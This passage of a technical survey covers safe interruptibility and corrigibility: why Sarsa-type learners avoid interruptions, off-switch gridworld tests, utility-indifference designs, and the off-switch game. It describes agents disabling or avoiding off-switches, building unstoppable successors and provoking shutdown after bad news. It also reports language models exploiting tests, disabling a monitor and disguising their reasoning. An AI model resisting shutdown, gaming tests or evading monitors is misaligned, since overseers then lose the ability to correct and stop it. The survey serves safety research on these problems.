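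A policy that is optimal without interruptions meets this standard trivially (Theorem 7). The policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions can fail it, which Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state example (Theorem 8). In state $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and leads back to $s_1$. In $s_2$, action $a$ gives 1 and action $b$ gives 0. Interruptions happen only in $s_2$, where they force the agent to take $b$ with probability $\theta \geq 1/2$. The discount factor is 0.5, and value is the discounted sum of rewards, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 2.

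| Policy, starting in $s_1$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Always $a$, without interruptions | 2 |
| Always $a$, with interruptions in $s_2$ | At most 1.75 |
| Always $b$, which never reaches $s_2$ | 1.8 |

The middle figure is $1+0.5\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times0)+0.25\times2$. Its last term is generous because it leaves out any further interruptions. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses $b$. It never touches the button, but it avoids the only place where its operators can interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, it would still choose $b$, and its value would stay 0.2 below the best possible value.

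### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Sarsa is a standard algorithm that, like Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After each step, both algorithms move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\times\text{target}.$$

Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in their update targets. Both targets add the reward $r$ to the discounted estimate for an action in the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, while Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next.

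Suppose the estimates are correct for the two-state task without interruptions. Then $Q(s_2,a)=2$ and $Q(s_2,b)=1$, because $b$ gives no reward now and the agent can receive 1 per step afterwards. The agent takes $a$ in $s_1$, receives 1 and arrives in $s_2$, where an interruption forces it to take $b$.

| Algorithm | Target for $Q(s_1,a)$ | After this interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | $1+0.5\times2=2$ |
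| Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\text{action taken})$ | $1+0.5\times1=1.5$ |
| Safe Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\text{action drawn from the base policy})$ | $1+0.5\times2=2$ |

If half of the visits to $s_2$ bring an interruption, Sarsa's targets for $a$ average 1.75. Its estimate for $b$ in $s_1$ is $0.9+0.5\times2=1.9$, so the Sarsa agent switches to $b$. Q-learning keeps its estimate of 2 for $a$, so its agent keeps entering $s_2$. Both algorithms learn that $b$ gives no reward in $s_2$, but only Sarsa lowers its estimate for $a$ as a result.

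Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's fix, differs from ordinary Sarsa only in that, after an interruption, it uses the estimate for the action the base policy would have taken. (The figure in the table assumes that the base policy picks $a$. While it still explores, it will occasionally pick $b$.) Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

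Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions because they learn about different policies. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the best policy while following another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the interruptions.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. One way to meet the last condition is for the base policy to choose actions at random with probability $c/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits to a state, and for the agent to obey the button there with probability $1-c'/\sqrt n$. With $c'=1$, the button works 90 percent of the time after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. The theorem allows any positive $c'$ up to 1, so a designer could choose 0.01, making the button work 99 percent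 of the time from the first visit, but the agent would then learn very slowly wherever people often interrupt it.

Designers could avoid the difficulty by training the agent without interruptions and adding the interruption operator to the finished policy, but Orseau and Armstrong study agents that keep learning while they work.

### A universal agent that does not resist

The requirement that every state be reachable from every other rules out most interesting environments, so Orseau and Armstrong also look for a safely interruptible agent that can handle any computable environment. AIXI does not qualify, because it may stop exploring too early to meet even the weak standard. This doesn't prove that AIXI would resist interruptions.

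Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed for all deterministic computable environments. It works through a fixed list of them and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history so far. Now and then it takes random actions for $\log t$ steps in a row. In the original design, such a burst begins at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. This would have required a bound of $1-1/\log(\log t)$, which Orseau and Armstrong consider too slow, so they raised the probability to about $1/(2\sqrt t)$. In the first million steps, the agent starts about 1,000 bursts of at most 14 steps each, so it spends less than 1.5 percent of its time on them.

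Theorem 18 states that this agent is weakly safely interruptible with $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agent crosses an environment off its list when a percept contradicts it. It can never cross off the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment and stays with it.
2. Suppose it settles on a wrong environment whose best policy keeps falling short in the real one. Then a fixed number of steps under either that policy or the truly best one would produce a percept that contradicts the wrong environment.
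3. Sooner or later, a random burst happens to contain exactly those actions, with no interruption in the middle. The agent then crosses off the wrong environment, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.
4. Bursts become rare, so the agent spends almost all of its time following a policy that is good enough.

"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. If the operators call for an interruption at every step, the chance of ten uninterrupted steps in a row is about 4 in a trillion around step one million. The bound also rises slowly. The agent obeys 93 percent of signals at step one million, 95 percent at step one billion, and 99 percent only after about $3\times10^{43}$ steps.

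Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. It shows that an extremely capable agent need not resist. But this agent evaluates its plans as if it will not be interrupted, so it doesn't maximise the reward it will actually receive. An agent that maximised that reward would choose $b$ in the two-state example, and the argument for resistance is about such agents. Clark similarly describes the guarantee as asymptotic and specific to certain algorithms, not a property of deployed agents in general.

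### Learning from someone else's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to several agents that learn side by side. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars receive a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which deters Adam from braking even though his controls still work.

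*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. Adam's brake would qualify. However, a tamper-proof switch does not prevent an agent from changing how willing people are to press it.

Each car here could be using an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem using two Q-learning agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random 20 percent of the time. If the first agent plays 0, it matches 10 percent of the time. If interruptions also force the second agent to play 1 with probability 0.9, this falls to 1 percent. The first agent observes only its own action and reward, so interrupting the second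 agent changes what the first learns about playing 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the requirement of optimality because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Their "dynamic safe interruptibility" requires that interruptions still allow unlimited exploration, and that each update of the estimates, given the current estimates, state and action, does not depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning agents that observe every agent's actions meet both conditions, but those that observe only their own do not, unless a signal tells them when any agent has been interrupted and they ignore the data from those steps. Deleting data is safe in this model because an interruption affects what follows only by changing which action an agent takes.

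### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. Its route passes through a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to step on a button.

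In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if no interruption occurs, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted run scores −100, which lowers the direct route's average to −29, so an agent that maximizes average reward takes the detour to press the button. But the test grades agents only on episodes without an interruption, where leaving the button alone scores 4 points more.

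Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press a button that disables the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow's result depended on details of the program. When the interruption replaced the agent's move, the algorithm had to record the move that was carried out, because recording the move Rainbow had proposed would have taught it that its own choice leads nowhere. They also switched off a standard part of Rainbow that learns from several consecutive steps at once, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy.

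The opposite behaviour does better in a companion test. The agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking makes it move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it makes its estimates as if it will follow the best policy from then on, even when the whisky prevents this. With Sarsa's update rule in place of Q-learning's, Rainbow walked round the flask.

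### The on-policy division breaks down

How an algorithm responds to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run, and in particular on whether its targets use the action that the policy chose or the one that was carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy algorithms does not predict this response, although the results above suggest that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones adapt to them. The paper studies any process that can change an agent's action between choice and execution, including interruptions, worn-out motors and supervisors who inspect the policy before it acts. In this setting "Virtual Sarsa", which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but learns the same policy as Q-learning.

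Langlois and Everitt also consider evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that, in their basic form, these methods maximise the reward received after all modifications, which gives them an incentive to avoid interruptions.

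One of their experiments shows the differences. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 percent of the time it ends up in the other place. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The last column gives the average result, calculated from these rewards.

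| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that was honest everywhere would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choice despite their poor scores, because they misbehave openly and the supervisor can therefore see that the reward is flawed.

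In simplified versions of the gridworld tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa began to disable the switch more often late in training, which the researchers attributed to instability. An algorithm that ignores modified actions ignores them whether or not they are harmful. Designers can still get the right behaviour in both tests by deciding how to record each event. If they record the step that the drunk agent intended, its stumbling counts as part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

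*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes Orseau and Armstrong as defining a corrigible policy, whereas it aims for a corrigible reward function. As a result, a team using Orseau and Armstrong's approach that keeps the same rewards but replaces Q-learning with evolution strategies loses the protection against the agent learning to avoid interruptions.

### Stops that end the run

All of these results concern interruptions after which the agent carries on. If an interruption ends the run instead, Q-learning can learn to avoid it, because its target then contains no estimate for a next state. Suppose half of all arrivals in $s_2$ end the run in the two-state example. The value of $a$ in $s_1$ is then at most $1+0.5\times(0.5\times2)=1.5$, less than the 1.8 from always choosing $b$, so Q-learning also learns to stay away from $s_2$. Whether the program records a button press as a forced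 action or as the end of an episode can therefore determine whether Q-learning learns to avoid the button.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for permanent shutdown. In its model, an "off" action leads to an absorbing state with zero reward. The paper concludes that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function, no choice of that function can make it meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every such environment. It proposes separate reward functions in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task.

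The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that every state remains reachable, which rules out both death and a switch that stays broken once the agent has broken it. Theorem 18 doesn't make this assumption, but it relies on a standard of optimality that even an agent stuck at the bottom of a lift shaft meets. An agent that keeps exploring may unintentionally destroy itself or its switch. Operators can intervene when they foresee this, but the agent must sometimes ignore them.

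### When an agent should take notice

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn about its task from an interruption. This assumption fits the warehouse robot that is interrupted because of rain, but it fits less well when a nurse takes the controls of the hospital robot because it is driving too fast, since that interruption may show how the robot should drive.

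Some robotics researchers therefore train policies to avoid interventions, which is the opposite aim. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows that this can also go wrong, because an intervention indicates that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done instead. In one test, an expert stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too quickly near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. The lander touched down successfully when training also kept the policy close to an earlier, imperfect one that contained some knowledge of the task.

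An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. The hospital robot might stop in a doorway with its medicine drawer open. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop at 2 a.m. every night. Operators would want the robot to arrange its work so that the stop does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution.

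An agent can also have trouble recovering after an interruption. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose sensors show only part of the traffic, so their policy keeps a running memory of the flight. During an override, someone else steers while this memory continues to update. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rose. The researchers then built versions that account for the interruption when they update their memory. Compared with the standard policy, the best version had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions and 69 percent fewer mission failures caused by interruptions, and it flew just as well when nobody interfered.

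These drones use information about interruptions that a safely interruptible learner should disregard when it estimates the value of its actions. The two aims are compatible in principle, since an agent could remember an override without treating it as a penalty. But the drone experiments measured navigation, not whether the drones learned to avoid overrides, and an agent with more information about when overrides happen is also better equipped to avoid them.

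Researchers have begun to use "interruptible" in another sense for language-model agents. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures how quickly web-browsing agents achieve a user's revised goal after being interrupted mid-task. These agents have to change their plans based on the information in the interruption, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's robot should go back to fetching boxes as if nobody had stopped it.

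## Indifference by compensation, and what it leaves undone

A safely interruptible learner leaves its button alone because it estimates values as if nobody will interrupt it again. Utility indifference is meant for an agent that foresees the press and understands what it will lose. The designers change the agent's goal rather than its forecasts, so that a press compensates the agent for exactly what it expected to lose. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the button.

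### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign that it is turning against humanity. The AI's obvious countermeasure is to take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because its plan would be simpler and less likely to fail without it.

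Designers could set the two values equal by hand only if they knew how much the AI valued defection, and in that case they would simply make defection worthless. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to know. Let $X$ be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and not if it comes out as 0. The new utility of a possible world $\omega$ in which $X=1$ is

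$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

Here $u$ is the original utility function, and $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the average utilities of the worlds that share $\omega$'s history up to $X$ and have $X=1$ and $X=0$, respectively. Worlds with $X=0$ keep their old utility. The two averages are now equal, so the probability of an explosion does not affect what the agent does beforehand.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI worked out in advance that $X=0$ was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. A person's decision to press a button is less suitable, because an agent can make the press depend on some other event.

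### The formula with a button

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to a button in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which includes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action $a_2$. The designers supply a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

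$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2)&\text{without a press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1)&\text{after a press}\end{cases}$$

with the correction term

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

Suppose the hospital robot assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to run and 0 to being shut down. There is a one-half chance that someone presses the shutdown button, and disabling it would reduce the robot's utility by 1.

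| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | 5 | 9 |
| With compensation | 10 | 9 |

Without compensation, a robot that leaves the button alone gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. With compensation of $f=10-0=10$, it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button.

A fixed payment $c$ for shutting down would be simpler. Leaving the button alone would then be worth $5+c/2$, disabling it 9, and making sure of a press $c$. The robot disables the button if $c$ is below 8 and tries to bring about a press if $c$ is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general when the payment is too low or too high. A payment of 9 would work here, but if the robot's work became worth 100, leaving the button alone would be worth 54.5 and disabling it 99, so the robot would disable it. The correction term avoids this because it depends on what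 the robot can currently expect.

After a press, the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of $U_S$, because $f$ doesn't depend on the final action. Before a press, the value of any action is

$$E[U;a_1]=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1],$$

because the correction makes the two cases equal. The agent therefore won't pay anything, however little, merely to make a press more or less likely.

The designers also have to choose when to calculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the value it expects once it has reached the button. Under this version, an agent may still take a route that avoids the button or turn itself into an agent without one. The paper suggests giving the agent the value it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

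### An agent that won't repair its button

Now suppose the button is broken, and repairing it would lower the value of the robot's plans from 10 to 9.9. The robot leaves the button broken. Even if the repair didn't lower that value, the robot would have no reason to make it.

Soares and colleagues describe the same problem with successors. An agent running a construction project writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that $U_S$ assigns −1,000 to the outcome where the button is pressed and the machines keep running.

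| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Value without a press | 9.9 | 10 |
| $U_S$ after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction $f$ | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The correction grows to offset the damage, so the agent saves 0.1 by building machines that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty.

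*Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, traces the failure to the minus sign in front of $U_S$. Anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. An agent that can rewrite its own code therefore has no reason to keep its shutdown function. If the designers instead stop the agent from anticipating later corrections, it will disapprove of future versions of itself that use different corrections. Soares and colleagues report that another version by Armstrong avoids the failure with successors but still makes agents take bad gambles, as if they had false beliefs.

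### Pressing the button after bad news

The compensated agent plans as though the button could not be pressed, because it considers only the cases without a press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the coin must have landed heads if there is no press, so this plan gets a value of 10 under the formula, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

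A more capable agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail. If it can't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that its operators press the button for it. It would also have reason to change operators who tend to press the button when things are going well by its own standards.

Arbital discusses several attempts to avoid this. One assigns a fixed weight, say 25 percent, to the case where the button is pressed, whatever the real probability of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits. The cases without a press then contain no impact, so the agent acts as if it had cut the risk to 25 percent.

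Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested looking for an action under which the assumed probability of a press matches the true one. With the asteroid there may be no such action, since the plan that each assumed probability recommends changes the true probability. Their full proposal ignores whatever causes the press, so tying the button to the asteroid achieves nothing. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave in another way, by giving the actual world little or no probability. Soares and colleagues also thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem with the coin. They expected the problem with successors to be harder, because it arises from the compensation itself.

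### What counts as shut down

The formula also assumes that someone has written $U_S$. If an agent runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world, saving its state to disk and cutting the power may be enough. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. An instruction to dispose of dangerous materials first could be carried out in ways its writers never intended.

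An agent can also leave helpers running. If the hospital robot has handed its deliveries to a fleet of carts, a $U_S$ that depends only on the robot's own motors treats it as off while the carts keep driving. The computing-power threshold that Goldstein and Robinson suggest has the same gap if it covers only the AI's own computers. $U_S$ therefore has to depend on the agent's earlier actions as well as its final one.

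*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a case in which the helpers are people. An agent that runs a car factory subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. When the operators end petrol car production, the agent can stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent may disband the club or must stop the members from founding another with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights as a boundary, so that "stop" means minimising motion and energy use within what the agent owns.

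He would prefer not to write a complete shutdown utility function in advance. After someone presses the button, the agent would only have to accept a new goal quickly, and the operators could then describe the stop they need, separately for each crane if necessary. This should be easier than foreseeing every situation, though it gives the operators less help in an emergency.

Compensation makes mistakes in $U_S$ hard to notice. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts on $U_N$ alone, so years of good behavior are no evidence that it will shut down safely.

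### Rewards that depend on events the agent can't influence

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several related techniques and illustrates them with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, and 1 if a human spot check finds a mistake. These checks happen 1 percent of the time. The robot gives everyone a wristband, for an average reward of 0.99 per guest. Judging guests honestly by their looks would earn about 0.50.

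One remedy makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't change this, so it stops handing out extra wristbands. But operators with a real button want the agent to respond to an actual press, not a hypothetical one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore also base the reward on the random spot checks, which the robot can't influence either. The robot behaves well with every guest because any of them might be checked.

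They also prove that giving an agent a constant reward whenever some event happens has the same effect as making it believe the event is impossible, provided the agent can't influence the event. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button violates this condition.

For an agent that changes goals during its run, they use a corrective reward, given once at the change. It equals the best value the agent could still have obtained under its old reward, minus the value it expects under the new one. They prove that the agent then pursues the old reward before the change and the new one afterwards. But they warn that this isn't stable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. To address this, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward.

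If we subtract only 99 percent in the construction example and the machines don't stop, the correction is $10+990=1{,}000$, and a press is worth $-1{,}000+1{,}000=0$. Building machines that don't stop is worth 5 on average, so the agent gives up 0.1 to build ones that do. But if the unstoppable machines already exist, a press is worth 0 and no press is worth 10, so the agent would give up as much as 5 to prevent the press. Because the agent cares slightly about a good shutdown, it also cares slightly about whether the button is pressed, and here a very large penalty multiplies that concern.

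### Holtman's factory

Holtman attributes part of the failure with successors to the model that Soares and colleagues used. Nothing in that model can change the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's own model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges any change to that function by the current one.

In his simulations, the factory agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides to end petrol car production and presses a button, which changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can use a tenth of its production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a delay. Holtman adds a one-time payment at the press,

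$$f_c=V(R_N)-V(R_S),$$

where $V(R_N)$ and $V(R_S)$ are the values that agents with the normal rewards and with the rewards after a press would expect from that point. In all five simulations he compares, the corrected agent stops lobbying, builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones.

The agent also protects the part of its reward function that takes effect after a press, but not the equipment it will need then. In one simulation, it won't give up one car to save its ability to build electric ones. Holtman therefore subtracts 10,000 whenever $V(R_S)$ falls below 5. The agent then saves the equipment, and when choosing between two equally expensive options for a second assembly line, it picks the one it can stop. The penalty only sets a minimum, so an agent that already expects 5 won't give up a car to expect 50. It also doesn't cover a line that builds only engines,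 because $R_S$ counts only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on agents generally preferring helpers that they can redirect.

He proves, under three assumptions, that the agent follows its normal rewards, including this penalty, before a press and the other rewards after it. The most important assumption is that the agent can keep its reward function intact. In one simulation, a visitor offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction, and the agent accepts an offer of six. With a further penalty of 10,000 for changing its rewards, the agent accepts only when the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. A very high penalty is also dangerous, because the agent might build defences against meteorites or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its rewards.

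The proof also assumes that the rest of the world can't react to which reward function the agent has. Without this assumption, the agent has a reason to build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent with reward function $R_S$. The device never goes off in practice, because the real agent has the combined function, but it does go off in the calculation of $V(R_S)$, which lowers that value and raises the compensation. This is again the effect of the minus sign that Arbital warned about. Holtman has a more complex correction that removes the third assumption.

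### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* changes what the agent imagines. Instead of supposing that no press happens, the agent supposes that it could refuse the resulting change of goal at no cost. The paper treats shutdown as one such change. The construction has three steps:

1. Add a choice to every action, so that the agent either refuses or accepts any update that arrives through an approved channel.
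2. Estimate how much reward each action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused.
3. Give the agent that estimate at once as its entire reward for the action, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it chose to accept.

With the robot's numbers from the first example, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button, accept | 5 | $10+\delta$ |
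| Disable the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept | 9 | $9+\delta$ |

The robot refuses under the original goal, but leaves the button alone and accepts under the transformed one. The change also removes the reason to build an arm that presses the button after tails. If the agent refuses every shutdown, the arm doesn't prevent the bad outcome, so building it is worth 5, the same as watching the coin.

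The paper proves that this works for any goal that doesn't directly value keeping itself, and that no other goal that accepts updates performs better by the original standard. Until the first update request, the agent collects as much of the original reward as before, provided the world responds to its actions and not to its goal. An extended version penalises creating agents that don't accept updates. This version requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and the paper leaves open how to write a complete one.

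In a small grid world with two kinds of shutdown signal, the transformed agent usually disabled the unapproved signal and accepted the approved one. Agents trained in other ways almost never did both. The paper also describes an experiment on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models received programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The figures are averages over the three models.

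| Instructions | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | Not told they could | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, and told they can disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped resisting the consequences. This is what the transformation should do, since it leaves the original goal unchanged. However, the researchers only described the transformed goal in the prompt, so the result shows that the models could follow that description but doesn't show that training would instil the goal.

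The paper also concedes that an agent may do great damage before anyone sends an update, or may block updates as a side effect of something else. If the agent loses nothing by disabling the channel, the transformed goal gives it no reason not to. Designers have to give the agent a real power to refuse, at least during training, and then rely on the bonus to stop it from using that power.

### The repairs against the four requirements

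The table compares each design with Soares and colleagues' four requirements for corrigibility. Where the papers include no verdict, the entries are based on the examples above.

| Design | Tolerates shutdown | Doesn't manipulate operators | Repairs a broken button | Keeps successors correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation (2015) | Yes | No, it may provoke a press after bad news | No | No |
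| Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward | Yes | Only about the change of goal | No | No, it loses nothing by deleting the correction |
| Holtman's agent | Yes, under his assumptions | Only if influencing the button has a cost | No, only the equipment it needs after a press | Partly, if $R_S$ covers what they do |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | Only about updates, if preventing them has a cost | No | Yes, given the list of actions |

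None of these agents would give up 0.1 reward to repair the button. Holtman's penalty depends on how well an agent with the rewards $R_S$ would do, which is the same whether or not the button works. A version of his agent without the penalty was willing to disable the button when doing so raised production by 1 percent for one step. He recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages, so that silence counts as a press. Under the corrigibility transformation, the agent values a repair as if the agent will refuse every update, so a working button is worth nothing to it.

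### Whether the agent should want its switch to work

The case for indifference is that it has few requirements. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that designers can apply it to a reward function they don't fully understand, and that it should still hold when the agent is far more capable than its designers. But they present it as a step towards agents that actively help people to correct them.

Arbital sets a higher aim than indifference. An agent should want to shut down when someone presses the switch, and should add a shutdown function to its own code if it finds none. Thorstad gives an everyday example of a preference that depends on a request. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it unless he asks the dog to drop it. Such a preference makes an agent obey a request it has received, but it doesn't stop the dog from eating behind a hedge, where nobody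 will ask.

An agent that aims to keep its off-switch working is also different from a shutdown-seeking AI, which aims to have the switch pressed. Suppose the designers give the hospital robot a reward of 1 for keeping its button in working order. The robot will now give up 0.1 of reward to repair the button. But it could still talk the nurses out of pressing a working button, so it needs the compensation as well.

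The designers must then decide how large this reward should be. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between preserving the ability to shut down and pursuing the normal goal, and they ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving that ability. They reject doing so "at all costs", because an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman's figures of 5 and 10,000 suited a toy model of a factory, and an agent in a hospital would need its own figures.

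Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice too much performance. In Holtman's simulations, for example, the agent gives up a step of production just before the button press to improve a petrol line that it will never use, because it plans as if petrol production will continue. The corrigibility transformation would lead to the same investment, since it values every action as if the agent will refuse updates. An agent that cared about what happened after the button press would avoid this waste, but it might also care when the button was pressed.

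Soares and colleagues ideally wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but they knew of no way to formalise this. Such an agent would not need a separate incentive to keep its shutdown button working. It would have its own reason to maintain the button if it expected its operators to notice mistakes that it could not.

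## Deference: when an uncertain agent leaves the switch to a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has its own reason to keep its off-switch working, and it needs no compensation when the human presses the switch, because a press is evidence that its plan was bad.

### The game

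The robot has a plan that is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows this value and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It bypasses or disables the switch and carries out the plan, which gives $U_a$.
- **Switch itself off.** This gives 0.
- **Wait.** It announces the plan and leaves the decision to the human, who either lets it go ahead ($U_a$) or switches it off (0).

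If the human always decides correctly, waiting gives $U_a$ when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which is $\max(U_a,0)$. Whatever $U_a$ turns out to be, this is at least $U_a$ and at least 0. The same must be true on average:

$$E[\max(U_a,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U_a],\,0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

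Suppose the hospital robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Option | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
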